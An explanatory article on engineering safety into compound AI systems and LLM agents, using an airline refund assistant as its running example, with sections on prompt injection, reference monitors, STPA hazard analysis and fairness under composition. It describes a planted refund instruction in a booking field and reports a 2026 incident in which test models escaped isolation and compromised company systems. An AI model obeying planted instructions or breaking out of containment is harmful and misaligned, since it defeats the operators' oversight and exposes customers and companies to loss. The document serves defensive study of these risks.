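# Responsible AI engineering for compound AI systems and LLM agents

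## What is a compound AI system, and what does it mean to engineer one responsibly?

Responsible AI engineering is the practice of designing, building, testing and running AI systems so that they meet explicit requirements for safety, security, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. These systems usually combine a language model with other components. A company's customer assistant, for example, typically connects the model to a search engine over company documents, to databases, to software that can take actions such as issuing refunds, and to filters that screen inputs and outputs. Harm can arise from any of these components or from how they interact, so the engineering has to cover both.

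### Models, compound systems and agents

Here, "model" means a trained language model by itself. It takes in text or other input and returns output. Large language models (LLMs) do this by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A model by itself cannot access yesterday's conversation, look up a booking or move money.

A compound AI system does its task through several interacting parts. The term comes from a blog post by Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, which counts repeated calls to models, retrievers and external tools among the parts. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) writes such a system as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* is the set of language models, *C* the set of other components and *D* the design that connects them. The formula is shorthand rather than a tool for calculation, but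 including *D* is useful because two companies can buy the same model and tools and still build different systems. For example, one might check a refund before paying it, while the other checks afterwards.

Most of these systems use retrieval and tool calls. Retrieval means fetching documents or records and putting them in the model's input so that its answer can draw on them. Usually, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. It converts the user's question the same way and gives the model the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A tool call is a model's request for ordinary software to do something, such as read a file or issue a refund. The model only writes the request, usually a tool's name and some values in a fixed format. A separate program reads the request, runs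 the tool and passes the result back, and the request can be checked before the tool runs.

An agent is a system in which a model chooses a sequence of actions and carries them out through tools to reach a goal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, contrasts agents with workflows, in which a programmer sets the path in advance. A program that always searches the fare rules and then has a model summarise them is a compound system and a workflow. If the model decides whether to search, what to look up next and when to pay, the system is an agent. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises the loose use of even basic terms such as tool calling and orchestration, and *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) defines agentic systems more strictly, requiring persistent memory, multi-step planning and self-correction as well as tools. The most important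 distinction for risk is whether the programmer or the model decides the order of the steps, because testers cannot list all the paths beforehand when the model decides at run time.

### One request through an airline's assistant

Suppose an airline runs a customer service assistant on its website. The assistant has an input filter, a memory of earlier conversations, retrieval over the fare rules, access to the booking database, a refund tool, an output filter and a model that decides which tool to call. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used a similar set-up in *τ-bench*, which simulates an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent had to follow a written policy while a second language model played the customer. In the successor benchmark, the agent can cancel a reservation, send a travel certificate or transfer the customer to a human (*Communication Policy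 Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, 2026).

A logged-in customer writes that her father has died, she cannot take Friday's flight and she would like a refund. She gives her ticket number. Her fare is normally non-refundable, but the airline makes an exception for bereavement if the customer asks before departure. Each step below includes one fault that can occur while the model behaves normally.

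1. The input filter screens the message for abuse and removes data that the model should not receive, such as card numbers. Airline ticket numbers have 13 digits, and a crude rule for card numbers deletes hers too. The model asks for the number, she types it again, and the filter deletes it again.
2. Memory supplies notes from earlier conversations. One note describes her ticket as fully flexible, which was true of a trip in March and is wrong for this one.
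3. Retrieval searches the fare rules. Last year's bereavement page is still in the index and ranks above the current page, so the model gives an accurate summary of a rule that the airline has dropped.
4. The model calls the booking database. The lookup software accepts any valid ticket number without checking that the ticket belongs to the logged-in customer, and one mistyped digit brings up a stranger's itinerary.
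5. The model calls the refund tool. The payment goes through but the confirmation arrives late. The connecting software counts the call as failed and repeats it, and the customer receives her money twice.
6. The output filter reads the draft reply, mistakes the mention of a death for a dangerous topic and replaces the reply with a standard apology. The money has already left. The customer, who knows nothing of this, starts again.

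A compound AI system can fail in ordinary ways that a test of the model alone would not find. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) lists tool invocation, stale or contradictory context, mismatched data formats and poor orchestration decisions as sources of failure, alongside the model's own reasoning. *Responsible Design of LLM-Based Systems*, from CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, adds that personal data can leak when a model calls an outside service, a privacy risk that a standalone model does not have.

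A tribunal has ruled on a fault close to the third one. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The page the chatbot linked to ruled out requests after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, but in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its site, whether from a chatbot or a static page. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular. A routine comparison of the chatbot's answer with the linked page would have caught the contradiction.

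Unlike these accidents, prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because the developer's rules, the customer's message, the retrieved passages and the tool results all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which sentences it should obey. A fraudster might type into the remarks field of a booking that head office has approved a full refund and that the assistant should pay it at once. When the agent later opens the booking, it may call the refund tool. The fraudster needs no access to the model or the airline's servers. The damage depends heavily on the rest of the system. An assistant that can only answer questions may give a wrong answer, while one with an unchecked refund tool may pay the fraudster.

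### Why developers moved to compound systems

By early 2024, 60% of LLM applications at Databricks, a data and AI company, used some form of retrieval and 30% used chains of several steps, according to Zaharia and colleagues. They gave four reasons for the shift to compound systems. First, a system can improve accuracy more than further training can. In their invented example, a model solves 30% of coding-contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise that to 35%, while a system that samples many answers and tests each one might reach 80%. Second, a model's knowledge stops at its training data, so current information and rules about which user may see which file have to come from elsewhere. Third, training cannot guarantee that a model will avoid a given behaviour, but a developer can at least filter its output. Fourth, a single model has one level of quality and one price, while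 applications need a range of both.

Better models have probably weakened the argument from accuracy since then. The arguments from current data and from access control still hold, because a model can't learn from training which seats are free on Friday or whose booking this customer may open. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that 24 months of releases had improved accuracy much more than reliability. Reliability here means consistent results across repeated runs, stable performance when wording or tools change, and confidence that matches actual success. The newest models came out after that study, so the gap may have narrowed.

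The survey by Chen and colleagues, revised in 2026, covers more than 220 papers and sorts the field into retrieval, agents, models that handle images and sound, and orchestration, which is the coordination of all the parts. Connecting the parts has become much easier. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between AI applications and tools that lets a developer build a tool once and use it with any compatible assistant. The common interface also helps attackers. Chen and colleagues report demonstrations in which agents connected this way leaked sensitive data and carried out unauthorised actions, and they conclude that authentication and isolation need to be designed together with the protocol. Businesses are adopting agents despite these risks. In a McKinsey survey that *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* cites, 23% of respondents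 were scaling up agentic systems and another 39% were experimenting with them.

### From a principle to something that can fail a test

Governments, companies and research institutes have published dozens of largely similar lists of AI principles. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses a summary of seven: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness, human control, and the promotion of human values. Few people object to these principles, but none is specific enough for a programmer to implement.

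A principle becomes engineering once it has a requirement precise enough to fail, a component that meets the requirement, a test that shows whether it does, and a named owner. Lu and colleagues ask for most of this directly. They want teams to trace each ethical requirement back to the people it came from and forward to the design, the code and the test cases, to define acceptance criteria in testable terms, and to assign responsibility by role, possibly with a testing leader for each principle. For the airline's assistant, the result might look like this:

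| Principle | Requirement | Component | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No ticket is worth more than one refund | Refund tool that rejects a repeated request for the same ticket | Cut the connection just after payment and let the software retry | Head of payments |
| Security | Text in a document or booking cannot trigger a refund | Check outside the model that the logged-in customer confirmed the refund | Plant false instructions in test bookings | Security lead |
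| Fairness | The same facts lead to the same decision in every language on offer | Refund conditions written in code | Run identical cases in each language and compare decisions | Customer service director |
| Privacy | Customers see only their own bookings | Lookup tool tied to the logged-in account | Ask for other people's bookings by number and by name | Customer data manager |
| Transparency | Every refusal names the current rule behind it | Reply template with a link to the rule | Compare a sample of refusals with the published rules | Product manager |
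| Accountability | Staff can reconstruct any refund | Log of inputs, tool calls and results | Pick old refunds at random and rebuild them from the log | Operations manager |

The principles in these rows require different kinds of work. Lu and colleagues treat privacy, safety, security and fairness as qualities of the whole system, much like speed or uptime in ordinary software. They say transparency, human control and accountability mostly require building functions, such as a screen that explains a decision or a way to contest it.

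Writing the test is hard. In *τ-bench*, an agent succeeds if the database ends in the right state and the customer has received the necessary information. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass while breaking the policy, for instance by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build agents, kept this scoring for its airline task. A language model judges whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but its judgment does not count toward the score. A team that tunes its assistant to raise this score gets no credit for making it follow the rules on the way to the right result.

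The choice of component matters just as much. The simulated airline implements some of its rules in software but states others only in the policy document, such as how many free bags a gold member gets in economy. The agent has to apply those rules itself, and nothing stops it if it gets the number of bags wrong.

### From algorithms to system design

Much early technical work on responsible AI concerned algorithms. Researchers could define certain kinds of fairness and privacy mathematically and prove that a method satisfied the definition. In a review of 159 studies, Lu and colleagues found that such methods covered only a small subset of responsible AI principles and had little connection to how teams specify, design and operate software. For example, a proof about a training method would not remove last year's fare page from the airline's index.

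A group at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, shifted its focus over a few years. In *AI and Ethics*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) argued for putting principles into practice through both the product and the process that creates it. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reported interviews with 21 scientists and engineers about how they applied ethical principles, and proposed design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems, as more concrete guidance. The group's 2022 roadmap extended this work to governance, development process and system architecture.

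In *Towards Responsible Generative AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) drew on 57 studies to produce a reference architecture for agents, a template showing which parts an agent needs and where safeguards attach. It places guardrails, which check or change what passes through, around user input, retrieved data, tool calls and output, and adds a "black box recorder" that keeps the inputs and outputs of each component. Lu, Zhu and colleagues also note that the agent's owner, the model's provider and the providers of outside tools may share accountability for what the agent does. They evaluated the template by mapping it onto two existing agents, MetaGPT and HuggingGPT. This is a fair check of whether the template describes real systems, but it does not show whether following the template makes a system safer.

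In the abstract of a talk listed as UTS's *Responsible AI Engineering*, Liming Zhu of Data61 described the approach as working at system level "without necessarily perfecting the underlying AI models". Researchers disagree about how far this can go, and some expect safety to come mainly from the model. Cabrera, Schooling and colleagues (2024), in *The Systems Engineering Approach in Times of Large Language Models*, take the systems side further than most and doubt that the AI community will solve these problems by itself. They observe that systems engineers start from requirements, while AI developers tend to explore and see what works. Their survey suggests that systems engineers have gaps to fill too. Of the 24 papers they selected, 21 dealt with reliability and with whether systems meet their requirements, but only about a third dealt with interpretability and accountability.

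## Is safety a property of the model or of the whole system?

AI developers put much of their safety work into the model. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, and before release they have experts attack it to find requests that still get through, a practice called red teaming. Policymakers have often focused on the model too, for instance by seeking an amount of training computation above which a model needs extra rules. These approaches assume that someone can judge a model safe or unsafe before anyone connects it to other components.

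Computer scientists, safety engineers and security researchers have each criticised that assumption. They agree that the surrounding system matters but disagree about how much of the safety work should stay with the model. It is also unclear whether safeguards outside the model will keep working as models improve.

### Context that the model cannot see

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that most safety questions cannot be answered without knowing where and how the model will be used. Its main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell its reader that a project deadline is close and that she needs to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker has no reason to show it to the model that writes the email. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including ordinary marketing.

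This problem would remain even if developers one day prevented all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, because the phishing request breaks no rule. Similarly, a propagandist can create disinformation by asking for accurate summaries of real news stories and adding the misleading context afterwards.

The airline's assistant faces the same difficulty when someone asks what time Ms Silva's flight lands. Her brother or a stalker might type exactly the same question, so no amount of training will help the model tell them apart. If the lookup tool is tied to the logged-in account, the model doesn't have to judge motive, because the tool releases the itinerary only to Ms Silva.

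Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing emails whether a model or a person wrote them. A company that hosts a model can also look for misuse by reviewing an account's hundreds of queries afterwards, which is much easier than judging each query as it arrives. They would still use red teams, but to find out what attackers will soon be able to do with a model rather than whether anyone can misuse it, since someone always can.

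Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than their title suggests. It mainly concerns misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and agree that developers should train models to refuse such requests. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but removed the example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the person pictured consented. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nudes can be worthwhile, because it blocks far less legitimate use than a refusal to write emails would.

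In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had made some important points and some incorrect ones. He thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. He argues that choosing between them takes skill, and he finds blanket statements that rule out either level unhelpful. This changes the question from where safety resides to where a developer should intervene. The two sides are fairly close on that question, since Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions are cases where the developer should intervene in the model. They disagree mostly about how common those cases are.

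Neither side offers a procedure for choosing, but the example of intimate images suggests one. A refusal trained into the model works well when the content is harmful in any context, or when refusing blocks little legitimate use. When the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends them, a part of the system that has information about the sender has to make the decision.

### Upstream and downstream safety

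*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) names the two professional traditions that have grown up around these levels. In upstream safety, developers examine a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen an application for it. They ask whether it could escape human control, or help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. They test it, have red teams attack it and retrain it when the results are bad.

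Downstream safety is the older discipline and began around 1950 with space flight and military equipment. Engineers start from a hazard in a particular setting, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong dose rate, and work back to the faults that could cause it. The safeguards they choose depend on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force, because frail people may move unpredictably around it. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

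A car safety standard allows engineers to assess a component without knowing which car it will go into. Engineers tried this with a flat electric motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the rear. The engineers had to consider every layout, which was more complex than analysing one actual car. A language model has many more possible uses than a motor, and tools can give a system abilities that its model lacks on its own.

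The two traditions also deal with very different failure rates. Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours of use, while the upstream evaluations that McDermid and colleagues looked at reported jailbreak success rates in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues do not conclude that the models were unacceptably dangerous, because the danger depends on how a model is used. For example, a jailbreak of the airline's assistant matters far more if the assistant can pay refunds.

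Upstream results are still useful downstream once someone translates them into questions about a specific system. "Distributional shift" means that a system encounters conditions unlike its training data, which is too general a warning to act on. For a self-driving car, it becomes a list of specific questions, such as whether French and German road signs differ in size or meaning. For the airline, a finding that a model handles dates badly would become the question of whether the assistant might accept a bereavement claim made after departure.

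McDermid and colleagues want to connect the two in a single safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The argument about the general-purpose model would be one module in it. They admit that their own side's established methods of analysis cannot fully assess general-purpose models. Upstream researchers know more about what such models can do and how they fail.

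### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that the *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts, confuses safety with reliability. He draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. Reliability is a property of a component, and engineers can test a model for it in isolation. Safety depends on how all the components, including the people who use the system and the procedures they follow, behave together in their surroundings.

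High reliability does not guarantee safety, because accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. The airline's double refund is one example. An engineer who tested the refund tool and the connecting software separately would pass both.

High reliability is not necessary for safety either. Dobbe gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. Some forecasts are wrong, but crews update them with live measurements, and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Similarly, if the refund tool checks the conditions itself, an airline can tolerate a model that sometimes misreads the bereavement rule, at least where money is concerned.

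Dobbe therefore wants engineers to set safety goals for the whole system first and derive the model's requirements from them. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, and suggests that many safety-critical applications should use simpler models or no AI at all. Part of his position follows from defining safety as a property of systems, which means no model can have it. He also makes an empirical claim, that a model's reliability is a poor guide to a system's safety. How far this holds probably depends on the harm. A model's refusal rate is a useful guide for content that is harmful in any context, but it is of very little use for refunds. Dobbe accepts that training and output filters can make a model more reliable, but he denies that anyone can claim safety on that basis alone.

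### Fair parts in an unfair system

Fairness has the same difficulty, and in this case it has been proved mathematically. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) mostly uses a definition called individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome. Formally, the difference between two people's probabilities of a positive decision must be no larger than the distance between them, which measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the task. Two equally qualified applicants are at distance zero for a job, so they must have equal chances of seeing an advert for it.

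Suppose a household goods seller and a recruiter compete for the only advert slot on a web page. Each decides independently whether to bid for a given visitor, the seller with probability *p* and the recruiter with probability *p′*. If both bid, the seller pays more and wins. The visitor sees the job advert only if the recruiter bids and the seller does not, which has probability (1 − *p*) × *p′*.

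Ana and Ben are equally qualified, but Ana is much more likely to buy household goods. With invented numbers, the formula gives:

| Visitor | Household advertiser bids (*p*) | Recruiter bids (*p′*) | Visitor sees the job advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

Each advertiser is fair when tested alone. The recruiter treats Ana and Ben identically, and the household advertiser's preference for Ana reflects a real difference in what she and Ben buy. Yet Ben is almost twice as likely to see the job. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks on which people differ at all, and any tie-breaking rule, there are individually fair advertisers whose combination is unfair. They also cite field studies that observed the effect in real advertising, though the theorem does not imply that every combination is unfair.

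They also propose a remedy in which the page first picks one advertiser at random and then lets only that advertiser decide. If the two advertisers are equally likely to be picked, Ana and Ben each see the job advert with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. However, the advert space is empty more often. Ana sees an advert 65% of the time instead of 90%, and Ben 45% instead of 82%.

A more obvious remedy, bidding more for all women when the advert reaches too few of them, can hide the problem. The recruiter may still lose every new mother to the household advertiser, which values them most, while reaching more of the other women. The advert would then reach as many women as men, but still no new mothers. The recruiter may never detect this in its own tests, because the law may forbid it to collect data on who is a parent.

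Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot reliably show whether the whole system is fair, since components that look unfair can also combine into a fair system. At the airline, a customer might need to pass a fraud check and meet the bereavement rule to get a refund. Each step could be fair by its own standards, yet together they could give two equally entitled customers different chances of a refund. A fairness test for the assistant therefore has to compare final decisions.

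### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and five other organisations, proposes that engineers treat the model as an untrusted component. Operating systems already treat ordinary programs this way. They limit which files a program can open regardless of what the program does, without trying to determine whether it is malicious.

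For an agent, the equivalent is a policy and a reference monitor, which is software outside the model that checks each requested action against the policy before the action runs. The cause of a bad request then matters much less, because the monitor blocks any action the policy forbids, whether a fraudster planted an instruction, the model made a mistake, or the model is pursuing a goal of its own.

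The paper sets out five established security principles and marks which of them eleven real attacks on agents violated. These are the counts in its table:

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data cannot reach places where the policy forbids it, even indirectly | 11 |
| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions that its present task needs | 6 |
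| Complete mediation | No request can get around the reference monitor | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the parts that enforce the policy | 2 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people who approve, configure or program the wrong thing | 2 |

Cutting an agent's permissions is a natural first step, but it may not be enough, because permissions that are reasonable alone can be unsafe together. For example, an agent that needs to read a customer's file and send messages could send the file outside the company. The system therefore also has to track where data goes.

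The counts are weaker evidence on how common each failure is. For two attacks, the paper's text names more principles than the table marks, so the smaller counts are best read as minimums. The paper cites Embrace the Red, a security blog that is also one of the paper's seven listed affiliations, for ten of the eleven attacks. The blog often reports stolen data, so it will naturally supply cases in which information flow failed. The table also covers only attacks that worked. It shows what those systems lacked, but testing the proposed safeguards would require building and attacking them.

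### Would a robust model be enough?

Models are becoming more resistant to prompt injection, but an airline still needs safeguards in the rest of the system. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark. The figure rose to between 5 and 6% when attackers could adapt their text over 100 attempts. Newer models may do better, but an attacker who can edit the remarks field of a booking can keep rewriting it.

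*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two reasons why a model should not be the only barrier. First, natural language leaves it unclear what a person has authorised. A customer who writes "just sort out my trip" may or may not have agreed to a large change fee. Second, models are fragile. A model may respond differently when the same request is repeated, and even one that always gives the same answer to the same text can go wrong when an attacker alters the text. A software rule that refunds go only to the original payment card holds on every attempt, as long as the software enforces it correctly and there is no other route to the money. Using a second model as the monitor would bring the uncertainty back, because no one can prove that it will apply the policy consistently.

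The two sides now hold similar views on this objection. The position paper concedes that defences in the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside it can require engineering effort and make the system slower and less useful. Anthropic concedes that protection in the model will never be fully effective and "can't stand alone". It adds that the model has to compensate wherever controls on its environment are missing.

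The harder problem for the systems approach is translating a policy into rules that software can enforce, which the position paper treats as an open research question. "Do not share sensitive data" is clear to a person, but software needs a definition of which data are sensitive, for whom and when. This is nearly the reverse of the difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which the model can interpret the words but may lack the facts about who is asking. The monitor can have those facts but can't interpret the words. At the airline, it can check the amount, the card and the customer's confirmation, but not whether a letter about a death in the family is genuine.

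Some harms fall outside what the monitor checks. The position paper covers actions and data flows, and explicitly excludes hallucination, the fluent invention of false statements. An assistant that gives a customer the wrong deadline for a bereavement fare has taken no forbidden action, so preventing that error still depends on the quality of the model and of the documents it receives.

### Can safeguards outside the model hold a capable one?

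The opposite objection is that models will become too capable for the system to contain. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 a shared service undid the isolation of internal test runs with reduced safeguards, and the models compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. No outside attacker was directing the models, so defending only against prompt injection would not have addressed the cause.

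The position paper treats the incident as a failure to apply its principles, in particular complete mediation, secure information flow and least privilege. It argues that the isolation had gaps, which does not show that isolation is impossible. That is fair, but hard to refute, because one could describe any escape afterwards as a gap in the implementation. The practical worry is that real systems depend on large pieces of general-purpose software with undiscovered flaws, and that a capable model may find them first. The paper concedes much of this, saying that isolation boundaries are difficult to build and check, especially when they rely on large shared services.

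It also gives reasons to prefer explicit policies that do not depend on perfect containment. People can read the rules, see why the system refused an action, and check both the rules and the software that enforces them before any attack. If they remove a permission and the enforcement stays correct, everything already forbidden stays forbidden. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, since improving one behaviour may worsen another.

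OpenAI's follow-up tests suggest that the safety of the model and the safety of the system are difficult to separate. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. This supports the view that safety depends on the whole system, but standing instructions work because the model has been trained to follow them. OpenAI is making changes at both levels. It is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access, and training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions.

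Greater capability also changes what the enforcing software has to withstand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* tells engineers to expect the model to attack the reference monitor, much as an operating system must withstand any input from a hostile program. It therefore recommends keeping the trusted parts small and single-purpose. For the airline, a payment service that accepts only a ticket number and a confirmation code is much easier to defend than a general-purpose server on which the assistant can run its own code.

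## How are a system's risks found and turned into requirements?

Before the airline can build a payment service that rejects bad refunds, someone has to work out how a refund can go wrong. Paying a fraudster is an obvious case, but refunding the same purchase twice is easier to miss. Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries have structured methods for searching for such cases, and researchers are now adapting these methods to AI.

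### From losses to constraints

Nancy Leveson, whose work Dobbe draws on, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from 2004 onwards as a working method for system safety. Analysts start with what people could lose and work back to the decisions that could cause the loss:

1. They ask what the people affected by the system value, and list the losses that matter, such as money, health or privacy.
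2. They draw a boundary around the parts that the designers can control and look for hazards inside it. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst circumstances.
3. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, sends control actions down and receives feedback. It also has a process model, meaning its information about the thing it controls, and that information can be wrong.
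4. They look for ways in which each control action could be unsafe. A controller may fail to give a command, give it when it should not, or give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order. If the action lasts for a while, the controller may also continue too long or stop too soon.
5. They look for causal scenarios, which are the reasons why a controller might do this. Common ones are a wrong process model, missing feedback and a faulty component.
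6. They write constraints that prevent the unsafe action or limit the damage.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) illustrates the boundary with a firm repairing a roof. The roof's bare edges are a hazard that the firm can fence, but it cannot fence the neighbour's roof.

The simplest constraint forbids a hazard. If the hazard is that the system pays refunds the rules do not allow, the constraint is that it must not pay them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, adds "if-then" constraints for what the system must do once it is in a hazardous state. For example, if the airline has paid a wrong refund, the tool must block further refunds on that booking and alert the payments team.

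### The refund tool, worked through

At the airline, the company could lose money it does not owe, and a customer could lose money she is entitled to. Three hazards could lead there:

- Wrong payment: the system pays a refund that the fare rules do not allow or the customer did not request.
- Missing payment: a valid refund stays unpaid.
- Conflicting records: the payment records and the booking records disagree about whether a ticket has been refunded.

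Conflicting records cost nothing by themselves. They become expensive when someone acts on the wrong one, which is why STPA separates hazards from losses.

In the control structure, a policy manager sets the refund conditions. The assistant (the model and the software around it) sends requests to the refund tool, which instructs the payment service. Payment confirmations and booking details come back as feedback. The assistant's process model includes the current fare rule, the departure time and whether the airline has already paid, and any of these can be out of date.

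| How the action is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The assistant requests a refund that the logged-in customer has not confirmed | Wrong payment | The tool pays only if the customer has confirmed this ticket and this amount |
| Not given | The assistant requests no refund for a customer who qualifies | Missing payment | Every bereavement claim that ends without a refund goes to a member of staff |
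| Wrong order | The assistant requests the refund before it cancels the seat, so the customer can still fly | Wrong payment | The tool pays only when the booking database shows the ticket as cancelled |
| Too late | The assistant sends the request after departure, although the customer asked before it | Missing payment | The tool applies the deadline to the recorded time of the customer's first request |
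| Continued too long | The connecting software keeps retrying after the payment has gone through | Wrong payment, conflicting records | The software checks the payment's status before each retry, and waits if it is pending |
| Stopped too soon | The connecting software gives up after a payment fails | Missing payment | The software alerts the payments team to any refund that is still unpaid after an hour |

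A refund request is a single command, so it cannot last too long. The retrying can, so it has its own two rows.

A constraint can create a new hazard. A tool that rejects every repeated refund request for the same ticket prevents double refunds, but it also blocks a second attempt when the first payment failed. Checking the payment's status avoids both problems. Similarly, if the airline cancels the seat before paying the refund and the payment fails, the customer has neither a seat nor her money until the alert reaches the payments team. Analysts therefore have to go through the table again after writing the constraints.

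The causal scenarios show how precise a constraint needs to be. The assistant might request an unconfirmed refund because a fraudster planted an instruction, because the model read "just sort out my trip" as consent, or because its memory held a note about another ticket. A rule that requires the customer's confirmation blocks the unconfirmed refund in all three cases. It fails if the customer confirmed something else, such as a change fee, and the software attached that confirmation to the refund. The confirmation therefore has to name the ticket and the amount.

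### From a requirement to a rule that software can check

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to derive rules for a calendar agent. In its example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the colleague an email that reveals the reason, with no attacker involved.

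The analysts derive a requirement from the user's privacy: notification emails must not contain private information without the user's permission. That is too vague for software to enforce, so Doshi and colleagues replace it with a rule that an event's details are private from anyone not attending it, and that no email may contain data that must be kept private from its recipient. The colleague is not attending the appointment, so the rule blocks the email even if no component identifies the appointment as sensitive. The rule also blocks harmless details unless the user approves them.

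They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing software in formal logic. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data. When they added the rules, it checked every sequence up to a fixed length and found no leaks. This is evidence that the rules are consistent and sufficient in the simplified model, but weaker evidence about a running agent, where the labels on the data might be wrong.

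### What changes when the system contains AI

Rismani and colleagues turned STPA into a guideline for AI called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They kept STPA's steps but changed how analysts interpret them.

Losses include social harms, such as unequal treatment, as well as injury and poor performance. The boundaries include collecting data, building the model and using it, because developers control those processes but can't control exactly what a model learns. The control structure also allows roles to change. Staff control an assistant that advises them, but if the airline requires them to follow the assistant's advice, the assistant controls them. Finally, analysts look for scenarios in which an update changes a model's abilities and existing safeguards no longer cover them.

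The guideline came out of three case studies: a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and the use of image generators for storyboards. In the sepsis case, one hazard was that the training data might include measurements taken only because doctors already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could partly learn to detect the doctors' suspicion, which would do little to warn them earlier. Another hazard was that a doctor might misread or overtrust an alert and make a wrong diagnosis. An accuracy test of the model alone could give acceptable results and still miss this hazard.

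In the image generator case, the diagram showed no feedback from the data scientists to the analyst who set the safety requirements for the training data, so the analyst could not see whether the team had met them. The airline has a similar gap if the policy manager publishes a new bereavement rule and never hears whether the old page has been removed from the search index.

None of the three systems was an agent, so the argument for using PHASE on agents is by analogy. The guideline also does not cover the last stage, turning scenarios into requirements. The lead author did the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. These checks make the hazards plausible but do not show how many she missed. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, and suggest that several analysts compare their lists.

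Language models can help draft these analyses, but using them adds another system that can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call, a report released with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

### Building risk up from the components

In compositional risk assessment, analysts work in the opposite direction, starting with each component's weaknesses and studying how they combine. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia and the security company Lakera AI developed a version of this method in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*.

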